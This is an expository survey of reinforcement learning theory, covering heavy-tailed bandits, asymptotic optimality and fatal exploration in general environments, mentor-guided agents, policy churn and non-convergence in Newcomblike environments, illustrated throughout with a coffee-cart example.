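These guarantees can fail if the designer supplies a bound that is too low. Suppose the agent assumes that no machine pays more than 1 euro, but the worse-looking machine has the jackpot of 400.4 euros. Until it hits a jackpot, the agent plays this machine about 12.3 ln T times in T rounds. The probability that none of these plays hits the jackpot is about 0.999^(12.3 ln T), which equals T^(−0.0123). This is 84 per cent after a million rounds and still 71 per cent after a trillion. In runs without a jackpot, the agent loses 0.2 euros on almost every round, so its expected regret grows roughly as T^0.988, almost as fast as if it never learned.

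Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bandit algorithms* that if an algorithm's regret is logarithmic on even one problem with bounded rewards, its regret grows as a power of T on some other problem with bounded rewards. The same holds within the wider class of distributions with a finite moment of some order above 1. They consider this a practical concern because designers often estimate bounds on the reward distribution from limited data.

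In Hadiji and Stoltz's simulations with ten options and 100,000 rounds, UCB's performance depended heavily on the assumed scale of the rewards. With a scale 100 times too small, its regret grew in proportion to time, and with a scale far too large, it chose almost at random. With a scale ten times too small, it also performed very badly when rewards varied widely, but it improved when they varied little. AHB, which does not need to be given a scale, did better than UCB with the correct scale. A version of UCB that estimated the range from the rewards seen so far performed about as well as correctly tuned UCB, though Hadiji and Stoltz could not prove a guarantee for it that matched their lower bounds. None of the simulated options had a rare jackpot, so the experiment does not test the case behind the theorem, in which the rewards seen so far give no information about the true range.

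Ashutosh and colleagues propose exploring slightly more than logarithmically. In the simplest version, the agent uses a margin of √(f(t) ln t/n), where f(t) grows without limit but more slowly than any power of t. For rewards without heavy tails, f(t) eventually exceeds the constant that the correct bound would have required, though this may take a very long time. From then on, regret is at most of order f(t) ln t. For rewards between 0 and 10, an ordinary UCB rule would use a constant above 50 in place of f(t), and f(t) = ln t reaches 50 only after about 5 × 10²¹ rounds. Ashutosh and colleagues therefore suggest adding a constant based on the designer's best guess. The guarantee starts earlier when the guess is good, but it eventually holds even when the guess is bad.

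Worst-case guarantees weaken more. In *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, Genalti and Metelli (2026) find a steeper trade-off for agents that don't know the bound on the moment than for agents that don't know the range. With finite variance, the regret on a fixed problem must be at least of order T²/F(T)², where F(T) is now the worst-case regret divided by the square root of the bound on the mean square. A jackpot of probability p widens the range in proportion to 1/p but raises the root mean square only in proportion to 1/√p. The guarantee therefore allows less regret from missing a jackpot, so the agent has to test for rarer ones. If F(T) grew more slowly than T^(2/3), the tests alone would add more regret than the guarantee allows, so F(T) cannot grow as slowly as √T.

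The next table gives the power of T in the worst-case regret. The last row is for a strategy tuned to do as well as possible when the variance is finite.

| What the agent knows | Finite variance (ε = 1) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and the bound on the moment | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| ε only | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| neither | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

If the agent knows both ε and the bound on the moment, the strategy of Bubeck and colleagues reaches the rates shown, up to logarithmic factors. Genalti and Metelli reach the same rates, also up to logarithmic factors, when the agent does not know the bound or knows neither value. Their algorithm is based on "explore then commit", which in its basic form tests every option for a scheduled number of rounds and then uses only the one that did best. An agent that knows how long it will run can therefore stop exploring before the end.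 But longer runs need longer tests, and no fixed number of tests is enough for a run with no end.

How much regret an unknown heavy tail causes depends on its shape. Do and Nguyen recover logarithmic regret under a condition that limits the ratio between two quantities. The first is the part of the best option's mean that comes from a rare event of probability p, and the second is the standard error of the option's other rewards after about 1/p tries, when the event has typically not yet occurred. The ratio is about 26 for the machine with the jackpot of 400.4 euros and about 800 for the one with the jackpot of 400,000.4 euros. For the cart's catering orders, which have infinite variance, it is below 3 if the rare event is an order among the largest 1 per cent. Moderately large orders give the agent some warning of very large ones, but it gets no warning of an isolated jackpot. An agent that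 lacks the constants of this condition can assume weaker and weaker versions of it over time. Its regret then exceeds a logarithmic rate by a factor that grows without limit, though the designer can make that growth as slow as they like.

### How rare exploration becomes

Exploration that never ends can still become extremely rare. An agent that tested inferior options in a fixed share of rounds would have regret proportional to T, which is worse than any of the rates in the table. With two options and α = 1/2, AHB explores on round t with a probability of about 1.86/√t, and when it explores, it picks an option at random. It makes about 3,700 exploratory choices in the first million rounds, or 0.37 per cent, and about 3.7 million in the first trillion, or 0.0004 per cent. The policy keeps changing, but it converges because the probability of choosing the worse option tends to zero.

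The speed of this decline depends on the tails. For every fixed ε above zero, Genalti and Metelli's algorithm brings the share of inferior choices to zero without knowing ε or the bound on the moment. But the decline is slower when ε is closer to zero, and they prove that no strategy can guarantee a single rate for all ε.

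## Exploration in arbitrary environments, and why it can destroy the agent

A bandit agent survives every bad choice and can choose differently in the next round. In other environments, a mistake can be permanent. If the coffee cart drives into the harbour, for example, it can't recover. An agent that is supposed to do well in every possible environment has to keep trying actions whose effects it is uncertain about, and some of these may destroy it.

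### Optimality without resets

In general reinforcement learning, the environment never returns to a starting point, and each reward may depend on the whole history so far. Usually the only restriction is that the environment is computable, which means that a program could calculate the probability of every observation and reward from the history. A policy also takes the whole history as input. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that such a policy can be a single fixed function even though the agent's behaviour changes as its history grows. For these agents, convergence therefore means that the behaviour settles.

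To compare values at different times, researchers divide each value by the sum of the remaining discount weights. This gives a weighted average of future rewards, which lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use it to define two standards, both based on the gap between the highest value any policy could achieve given the history so far and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows. A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero.

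Both standards compare the agent with the best it can still do from its current position. A cart at the bottom of the harbour therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter regret this consequence but think it is unavoidable in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

### Exploring forever with vanishing probability

Lattimore and Hutter write that a strongly optimal agent "must eventually stop exploring", but Cohen and colleagues prove that it must try everything infinitely often. Both statements can be true because Lattimore and Hutter consider only deterministic policies, which never choose at random.

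Suppose the station gives a reward of 0.5 every day and the market gives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, one day at the market lowers the cart's value by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If a deterministic cart went to the market infinitely often, its value would be at least 0.05 below the optimum infinitely often. To be strongly optimal, the cart must therefore make its last visit by some day T. But a second town could be identical except that a visit after day T raises the reward to 1 on every later day. The cart never makes that visit, so it can't tell the towns apart and earns 0.5 in both. After day T, the best policy in the second town is worth 0.9, so the cart stays 0.4 below the optimum. No deterministic policy can therefore be strongly optimal in every such town.

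Lattimore and Hutter prove this for every computable discount function, using longer detours where necessary. They also show that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all computable environments, because an environment could calculate the agent's next action and reward only the other actions. For some discount functions, even an uncomputable deterministic policy can't be weakly optimal. One such function gives step k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), so that an agent plans further ahead as it gets older.

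A random policy can avoid the dilemma between missing the higher reward and losing reward by searching for it. If the cart visits the market on day t with probability 1/t, the gap in the first town is at most 0.5/t and tends to zero. The cart still visits infinitely often, so in the second town it will eventually find the higher reward. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) identify this as the key advantage of random policies. In the terms of the first section, the policy converges but does not stop.

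### How agents decide when to explore

Exploring with probability 1/t on day t is not enough in every environment. If the cart can learn something new from the market only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of exploratory visits on those days is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1 in total. The chance that the cart never explores on any of them is about 29 per cent. Reducing the exploration probability more slowly would solve this case, but in another environment the opportunities to learn could be even rarer.

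The best-known solutions start with a Bayesian agent, which gives every environment in the class a positive probability and updates these probabilities as it learns. AIXI, the standard theoretical model of such an agent, maximises expected reward under its beliefs and may stop exploring too early. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding an exploration rule can reduce this problem.

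One such rule is Thompson sampling. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the agent follows each policy long enough to cover nearly all of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, covering 99 per cent takes 44 days. The probability the agent assigns to the true environment never falls to zero, so it keeps drawing that environment and learns what the best policy yields. If it draws a false environment in which a different policy would yield more, it discovers the error by following that policy.

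Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap tends to zero. This doesn't guarantee that the gap tends to zero in a single run, because the agent may still occasionally commit to a bad policy for a whole period. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but convergence of the expected gap alone doesn't imply weak optimality either.

BayesExp is a weakly optimal agent that explores in bursts. It calculates how much it could expect to learn by exploring, measured by the KL divergence between its beliefs after exploring and its current beliefs. If this expected information gain exceeds a threshold, the agent spends a whole period on the actions from which it expects to learn the most. Otherwise it maximises expected reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time, and *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that BayesExp therefore explores infinitely often. The bursts become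 rarer because the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much it can learn in total.

Inq, the agent that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019, is strongly optimal if it doesn't plan further and further ahead as it ages. It considers exploratory expeditions of every length m and takes the next step of each with a probability proportional to its expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)). It makes a new random choice at every step. If it committed to whole expeditions, its value would drop each time it began a long one. Because Inq can learn only a finite amount, its total probability of exploring tends to zero.

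This guarantee is little help in predicting how long learning takes in practice. The probability of taking each step of a given ten-step expedition is at most 1/1,100, so Inq completes that expedition through these random choices at most once in about 2.6 × 10³⁰ attempts. Cohen and colleagues also show that no computable policy, random or not, can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They tested an approximation of Inq in small grids. It did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling in a 10-by-10 grid, and better than Thompson sampling in a 20-by-20 grid.

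A newer agent, AIQI, predicts the return from each action instead of modelling the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) claims that AIQI meets a looser form of the strong standard that allows a small remaining gap ε. Deterministic policies fail even this looser standard when ε is below 1/4.

### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

Now suppose that a ramp near the station leads down to the harbour, and that the cart has at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up in the water each time it drives down. It passes the top of the ramp infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly optimal cart will drive down infinitely often too, provided that its value in the real town does not approach 1. In outline, the proof is as follows:

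1. Suppose the cart drives down exactly n times and then never again.
2. Imagine another town that is identical until the cart drives down for the (n + 1)th time. From then on, it pays the maximum reward of 1 forever. This town is computable, so the cart must be asymptotically optimal there as well.
3. The cart never makes that trip, so it has the same experience in both towns. In the imaginary town, however, the best policy is worth 1 whenever the cart is at the ramp, and the cart's own value stays below 1 by some margin.
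4. The gap therefore doesn't tend to zero in the imaginary town, which contradicts strong optimality.

Cohen and colleagues extend this argument to any finite sequence of actions from a computable policy, starting from any recognisable kind of situation that recurs infinitely often. They call the result the "Try Everything" lemma. The rest of the proof uses the cart's chance of surviving n trips, which is at most 0.99ⁿ. This bound is 37 per cent for 100 trips, about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 trips, and zero for infinitely many.

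The resulting theorem is that any event, good or bad, will with probability one either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if no recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing much of its ability to act.

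That reasoning is less secure than the theorem. If the town builds a wall across the ramp, the cart can't reach the harbour but can still sell coffee. Cohen and colleagues themselves say that a chess program that can't destroy itself is not incapacitated in any ordinary sense. They leave the definition of destruction open and note that, under some definitions, destruction could become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to a loss of ability.

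A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, but only for opportunities that recur in a positive share of all time steps. If the cart passes the ramp on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, weak optimality doesn't require it to keep driving down. We can't tell from either version of the theorem how soon the event will happen.

### When an agent could stop exploring

The No Heaven assumption requires that the agent's value not approach 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of the period that largely determines its value. The assumption matters because an agent with near-maximal value has almost nothing to gain from exploring. If its value is 0.999, even an action that led to permanent maximum reward would raise that value by at most 0.001.

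Cohen and colleagues therefore describe a possible way out. People could decide to give an agent near-maximal reward forever and design it to recognise that decision. The agent could then stop exploring, which they say "would basically amount to freezing the agent's policy". It would need to know that the reward will last, which a long run of high rewards doesn't establish. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq would keep exploring anyway because, according to Cohen and colleagues, they try everything even if No Heaven is false.

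Cohen and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their results don't cover unbounded rewards. If rewards have no upper limit, no income is near-maximal, so an agent might never be able to stop exploring. Whether this inference holds depends on the sense in which rewards are unbounded.

In the milder case, each town has a highest possible reward but the cart doesn't know it. The main step of the proof still works, and no longer needs the No Heaven assumption. If the real town never pays more than 12 euros a day, the imaginary town can pay 13 euros a day after the next trip down the ramp. So any agent that is strongly optimal in all such towns must keep trying everything. But this doesn't show that such an agent exists. The proof that Inq is strongly optimal uses the limit on rewards to ignore everything beyond a certain number of steps. Without a common limit, a large enough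 reward beyond that point could still matter.

If rewards can also grow without limit within a single town, no agent can be strongly optimal in every computable town. Suppose the station pays t² euros on day t and the market pays nothing. Values are still finite with a discount factor of 0.9, but visiting the market on day t lowers the cart's value by 0.1t². If the cart went with probability 1/t, its expected loss would be at least 0.1t, or 100 euros on day 1,000. For this loss to vanish, the probability must fall faster than 1/t². Such probabilities have a finite sum, so the cart eventually stops visiting the market.

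Then, for some number n, the cart has a positive chance of making exactly n visits. In another town, visit n + 1 doubles all later profits. If the cart never makes that visit, that town's best policy is eventually worth about 1.8 times as much as the cart's, and the gap grows without limit. The same reasoning rules out weak optimality. Randomness no longer helps, because the loss from exploring can grow faster than the probability of exploring can safely fall. This argument does not rule out a less demanding standard, which requires only that the gap shrink to zero as a fraction of the best value.

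### Undefined expected utility

Unbounded rewards create a more basic problem for Bayesian agents, which may be unable to calculate which policy is best. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc shows that for an agent that considers every computable environment, a computable utility function gives finite, well-defined expected utilities only if it is bounded. In his setting, the agent submits a number and the environment returns another.

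In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extends the result to agents that interact with their environment over time. He assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description. If the utility function is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it also has no lower limit, the expected utility is always undefined.

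Expected utility is a sum in which each hypothesis contributes its probability times its utility. If the i-th hypothesis had probability 1/2ⁱ and predicted a utility of 2ⁱ, each would contribute 1, and the sum would be infinite. Giving later hypotheses much lower probabilities does not necessarily prevent this, because short programs can produce very large numbers. The largest output among the first i programs that halt exceeds any given computable function of i infinitely often. De Blanc uses these programs to construct environments whose utility outgrows the reciprocal of their probability, however quickly the agent's computable lower bound on probability falls.

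More experience doesn't solve the problem, because after any finite history, infinitely many hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen and predict enormous rewards later. Discounting doesn't solve it either, because those rewards can be large enough to make up for the delay. The problem can arise even when each hypothesis has bounded rewards. A cart that assigned infinite expected utility to both staying and moving would have no basis for choosing between them.

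De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this problem: making utility depend on something other than the agent's perceptions, using an uncomputable utility function, considering a smaller set of hypotheses, or bounding the utility function. He suggests that bounding the utility function may be the simplest. Heavy-tailed bandit algorithms consider a smaller set of hypotheses, because they require bounds on the moments of the reward distributions.

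More recent work still needs a restriction. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from sums of rewards to a much wider class of utility functions. It proves that an optimal policy exists if utility is continuous, meaning that any two histories with a long enough common beginning have nearly the same utility. With finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, every continuous utility function is bounded, so the theorem doesn't cover unbounded utility. The paper's example of a discontinuous utility function with no optimal policy is essentially an undiscounted version of the cart's payout game.

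Wyeth and Hutter also consider hypotheses that stop making predictions after a finite time, which can be interpreted as a chance that the agent might die at that point. In their example, one action safely gives a reward of 1, while the other gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With their discount weights, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one 2/3. An agent that already has the right beliefs about this danger can avoid it. However, Wyeth and Hutter see no strong reason to think that a missing prediction usually corresponds to a real chance of death, and suggest treating it as ignorance instead.

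### Ways to avoid fatal exploration

Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out fatal exploration by assuming that environments are ergodic. In an ergodic MDP, an agent following a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability one, so it can recover from every mistake. Leike and colleagues use a similar assumption to prove that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that without such an assumption, no agent can guarantee this in general environments, because it may fall into a trap before it knows where the traps are.

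Ergodicity is a reasonable assumption if designers can make the agent's mistakes recoverable, as they can in a simulator. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents letting children risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. They warn that an algorithm that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically in an environment that isn't ergodic.

Critics in online discussions have also objected to the demand that the agent be optimal in every computable environment. These environments include worlds in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, or in which driving into the harbour for the hundredth time brings permanent bliss. An agent that could rule out such worlds would not have to test them, and the proof of the theorem would fail. The reply is that more ordinary uncertainty still forces a choice between taking risks and giving up potentially valuable knowledge. This is plausible, but it doesn't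 show that the agent will try everything, as the theorem concludes. An agent with a sufficiently accurate model could explore only where it expects no permanent harm, just as a person can try new foods with good reason to believe that none of them is poisonous.

Another suggestion is to require only that the agent maximise expected reward under its prior beliefs. Such an agent can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. But how much it explores depends on those beliefs, and almost any policy is optimal under some prior. This requirement therefore doesn't ensure that the agent balances learning and safety sensibly.

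Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, who could be a human or a trusted program. Their agent, Mentee, normally maximises expected reward under its beliefs, but at each step it may instead let the mentor choose the action. The probability that it defers depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy by watching the mentor for various lengths of time. If its initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a finite amount, so this probability tends to zero.

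In the limit, Mentee's value is provably at least as high as the mentor's. Its predictions about the results of both its own policy and the mentor's become accurate, so if the mentor's policy were better, Mentee's predictions would reflect that. The theorem requires that Mentee not plan further and further ahead, and that it assign positive probability to the true environment and the mentor's actual policy from the start. The mentor needn't be an expert, and Mentee may outperform it.

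This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since Mentee may never discover a good policy that the mentor doesn't reveal. It also doesn't fully guarantee safety. Mentee never explores on its own, but it may still destroy itself by taking an action it wrongly predicts will be rewarding. If a mentor could recognise every dangerous action in advance, Cohen and colleagues would prefer to let the mentor block those actions. They designed Mentee for cases where the mentor can't recognise some dangers but avoids them out of habit or unfamiliarity.

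The experiment placed Mentee in a 10 by 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and was at least five moves from the start. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than the mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps, while the other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The experiment shows that a mentor with little skill can be useful, but this one knew exactly where the traps were, and a human mentor in an unfamiliar environment would not have such perfect knowledge of the danger.

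## The view that agents with limited capacity keep changing under any reward

Limited capacity, like exploration, can keep a policy from settling. The convergence proofs for Q-learning assume a table with a separate entry for each action in each state, but an agent in a large world has no room for such a table. It must store its estimates in fewer numbers than there are situations, so updating one estimate also shifts others. On this view, lasting change comes from this approximation, from finite memory and from environments that respond to the agent, so limiting reward would not end it.

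### How a cycle arises

Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, construct three small problems that show the mechanism. The coffee cart can stand in for their agent. Each morning it chooses between a northern route, past the park and then the quay, and a southern route, past the church and then the stadium. On either route it pays a 1 euro fee at the first stop, then earns 1 euro at the quay or 3 euros at the stadium, so it nets nothing on the northern route and 2 euros on the southern route. The value of a stop is the net amount the cart will earn that day from when it arrives there, which is 0 at the park, 1 at the quay, 2 at the church and 3 at the stadium.

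The cart has room for only two of these four values. It uses one number for both the park and the stadium, and another for both the church and the quay. It learns the values along its current route, switches to whichever route has the more valuable first stop, and repeats:

1. Driving north, the cart learns 0 for the park and 1 for the quay. The church shares the quay's number, so it also gets a value of 1, and the southern route looks better.
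2. Driving south, the cart learns 2 for the church and 3 for the stadium. The park shares the stadium's number, so it gets a value of 3, and the northern route looks better.
3. The cart drives north again, and the cycle starts over.

At each stage, the cart's estimates are exactly right for every stop on its current route. Its estimate is wrong for the first stop on the other route, which it doesn't visit but whose value it needs to choose a route.

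Moving the same payments to different stops changes the outcome, even though the northern route still brings in 0 euros and the southern route still brings in 2 euros.

| Park, quay | Church, stadium | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|
| −1, +1 | −1, +3 | switches routes forever |
| +1, −1 | +3, −1 | keeps the route it starts on |
| +1, −1 | −1, +3 | always ends up on the northern route |

In the last case the policy converges to the worse of the two routes. Even a cart that starts on the southern route and evaluates it perfectly switches away from it, because the stadium's value of 3 makes the park look better than the church.

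Smaller learning steps don't prevent these outcomes. Young and Sutton ran Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.05, and it oscillated in the first problem and consistently ended on the worse route in the last problem. They also tested actor-critic algorithms, which change action probabilities gradually. In the first problem, these settled on a random mixture at which both routes looked equally good. For the cart, that means choosing each route half the time and earning an average of 1 euro a day instead of 2.

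Greater capacity helped in versions of the same problems for DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. A network with four hidden units learned to perform well in all three problems. With two hidden units, the agent kept switching in the first problem. In the third, it usually settled on estimates that favoured the worse route, but it kept switching in 7 of 30 runs. Young and Sutton expect capacity to matter more as agents face larger worlds, but they note that leading agents for Atari video games already used about a thousand times as much memory as the games themselves.

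Whether the policy keeps changing also depends on the algorithm. Monte Carlo policy gradient adjusts the policy using the total rewards the agent receives, without estimating the value of states it rarely visits. If its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, it can't cycle, though it may stop at a local optimum. Its updates are noisy, which is one reason designers often prefer methods that estimate values.

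### Converging to a region

The cart's preferred route can keep switching even if its estimates converge. Suppose each of its two numbers is the average of everything it has learned for the stops that share it, so each new day changes it less. If the cart has driven south on a share f of all days, the number for the park and the stadium is 3f, and the number for the church and the quay is 1 + f. The southern route looks better when f is below one half, and the northern route looks better when f is above it. The share therefore tends to one half, and both numbers tend to 1.5. The cart never settles on one route, because after enough days on either, the other would look better.

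In other problems the estimates themselves may not converge. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000) studies SARSA(0), the basic form of SARSA, with estimates that are linear functions of a set of weights. The algorithm was already known to move back and forth between policies in some problems. Gordon proves that, with probability one, the weights converge to a bounded region, though not necessarily to a single point.

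The proof treats the agent as if it were evaluating one policy at a time. While the greedy policy stays the same, each update on average moves the weights towards the target values for that policy. When the policy changes, the target changes too. There are only finitely many greedy policies, so a large enough sphere encloses all the targets. Weights far outside that sphere move inwards on average under any of these policies.

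The theorem requires the usual shrinking step sizes, constant exploration and a policy that changes only between episodes. Rewards need only have finite means and variances. Bounding individual rewards wouldn't shrink the region to a point, because the targets depend on average rewards, which are already bounded in a finite problem. Gordon calls the bound on the region too loose to show that the estimates are useful. Q-learning has no such guarantee, because its weights can diverge with linear approximation.

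### Constant step sizes

Many agents keep their step size constant so they can keep learning, but this makes their estimates fluctuate even when they store a separate estimate for every action. With a step size α, a reward from k tries ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ in the current estimate. Because old rewards lose weight, the noise in new rewards never averages out completely.

This noise can change which action looks best. In the bandit version of the cart, suppose daily profits at the station and the market are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 euros. If α = 0.1 and the cart keeps trying both places at random, the station's estimate will be higher than the market's about 2 per cent of the time. With α = 0.01 this happens less than once in ten billion days, but the estimates take about ten times as long to adjust to a real change in demand.

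### Policy churn

Each update to a neural network can affect its outputs for all states, so its policy can change much faster than a tabular agent's. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured this change in DoubleDQN and R2D2, two successors of DQN, on 15 Atari games. They counted how often each network's greedy action differed from that of a copy one update older, using states from the agent's stored experience.

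A single update changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN and 6 per cent for R2D2. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10 per cent of states, and the median answer was 1,000. At the observed rate, an agent changes its greedy action about a million times per state over ten million updates. After scores had levelled off, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5 per cent of states.

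Schaul and colleagues took partly trained DoubleDQN agents and removed possible causes of churn one at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the distribution of the training data or replaced the agent's moving learning targets with the returns it had received. It fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. In separate tests, duplicating actions had little effect, but an algorithm that widened the gap between the best action's estimate and the others reduced churn substantially. They conclude that churn most likely requires both a network in which every update can affect all states and a noisy learning process. Consistent with this, lowering the learning rate reduced the churn that remained after convergence in a simple game called Catch.

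These results only partly support the view. Schaul and colleagues doubt that cycles like the cart's explain churn, because their networks had enough capacity to represent the values well, and deeper networks churned more. Shared parameters can therefore cause rapid change even when capacity is sufficient. There is also some evidence that limiting reward does not prevent churn. DoubleDQN, which received clipped rewards, churned at a similar rate to R2D2, which received unclipped ones. But the agents differed in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward.

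Much of the churn was also harmless. In Catch, the later changes occurred mostly in states where the choice of action made no difference, and they became rarer in states where it mattered. In Pong, churn eventually seemed to decline when the agent took no random actions. A high rate of churn therefore doesn't show that performance is still changing.

Churn may even help agents explore. DoubleDQN normally took 1 per cent of its actions at random, but it still learned well in many games when Schaul and colleagues removed these actions after the first 2 per cent of training. They also had the agent act on an old copy of its network, refreshed only every 7,500 updates, which removed much of the churn from its behaviour. This sometimes lowered scores, and when they removed the random actions as well, performance collapsed in most games. A copy refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the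 benefit, so the agents had far more churn than they needed for exploration.

### Attempts to reduce churn

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, argue that churn can also harm learning because its effects build up. An update to the value network changes estimates for states outside the current batch, and so changes which actions look best. An update to the policy network changes actions in other states, which changes the values the agent learns from next. Each kind of churn can therefore bias later updates and cause more of the other.

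Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty to the training objective. At each update the agent draws a second batch of states, and the penalty grows with the difference between the network's current outputs on that batch and its outputs one update earlier. Tang and Berseth report that this significantly reduced churn in several algorithms and improved scores in most tests. One of the algorithms was PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy moves in each round of training, but only on the states in the current batch. The table gives final scores averaged over six runs on simulated walking tasks, for networks four times their usual width.

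| Task | PPO | PPO with CHAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,014 | 4,917 |
| Humanoid | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d | 3,795 | 4,668 |

CHAIN reduces churn without removing it, so its higher scores don't contradict the finding that churn helps exploration, and they don't show that the policies converge.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) tested SV-PPO, a version of PPO that evaluates each policy for longer before changing it. SV-PPO updates its target policy only after a convergence measure has stayed below a threshold for four rounds in a row. In one test with several rooms, it made 40 such updates in 195 rounds and reached the optimal policy. Ordinary PPO learned to avoid a room on the best route because its value network generalised wrongly. This evidence comes from a single test. Longer evaluation also would not help the cart choose between its two routes, since its estimates for the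 current route are already exact.

### Environments that respond to the policy

An agent with a full table and bounded rewards can also fail to converge if its environment responds to its policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). Other drivers who know that these cars rarely take risks may cut in front of them more often. The result of careful driving then depends on both how the car usually drives and what it does at that moment.

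Bell and colleagues prove that, in such environments, an agent that learns values can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected value, given that the agent follows that policy. The theorem assumes that the agent becomes greedy in the limit and that its value estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If some other action were better under the limiting policy, the agent would eventually estimate that action's value as higher and move away from that policy.

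One example is *Death in Damascus*, a puzzle from decision theory. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts the traveller's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. Escaping is worth 10 and meeting Death is worth 0. If the traveller stays in Damascus with probability p, staying is worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 10p. The two values are equal only when p is one half, so choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with a value of 5.

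Suppose an agent takes the action with the higher estimate 99 per cent of the time. While it prefers Damascus, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing is worth 9.9. Once its estimates reflect this, it prefers Aleppo and the two values swap, so the agent can never settle. Its policy at any moment is worth 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 9.9, or about 0.2. Reducing exploration lowers this value further, because Death can then predict the agent's choice more reliably.

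If transitions and rewards vary continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but the agent may be unable to reach it. Bell and colleagues show this for softmax agents in a problem with three actions. The only ratifiable policy there is to mix the actions evenly, which softmax agents can do, but learning tends to push them away from that policy when they get close. In some problems, even the long-run share of each action may fail to converge.

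In other cases, the only policy an agent can converge to is a poor one. In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent takes either a closed box or both that box and a second one, and a predictor fills the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the second. In Bell and colleagues' version, taking one box is worth 10p and taking both is worth 5 + 10p, where p is the probability that the agent takes one. Taking both is worth 5 more whatever p is, so it is the only ratifiable policy. But an agent that always takes both gets only 5, when it could get 10 by always taking one.

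Bell and colleagues think that most real environments respond only partly to an agent's policy. Their theorems show that convergence can fail in such environments, but not how often it does.

### What a finite agent can converge to

Every agent that runs on a real computer has finite memory. Abel and colleagues describe such an agent by a finite set of internal states, each of which includes its weights, its memory and everything else about it. Fixed rules determine its action probabilities and its next internal state, so learning is simply movement from one internal state to another. They define convergence for these agents in two ways:

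- *Limiting size* concerns behaviour. At each time t, the agent's minimal size is the smallest number of internal states that could reproduce its behaviour from then on. Limiting size is the value this number approaches as t grows, and the agent's behaviour has converged once the number can't fall further.
- *Limiting distortion* concerns performance. At each time t, distortion is the largest difference in expected performance between any two moments from then on when the agent is in the same internal state. Limiting distortion is the value this difference approaches.

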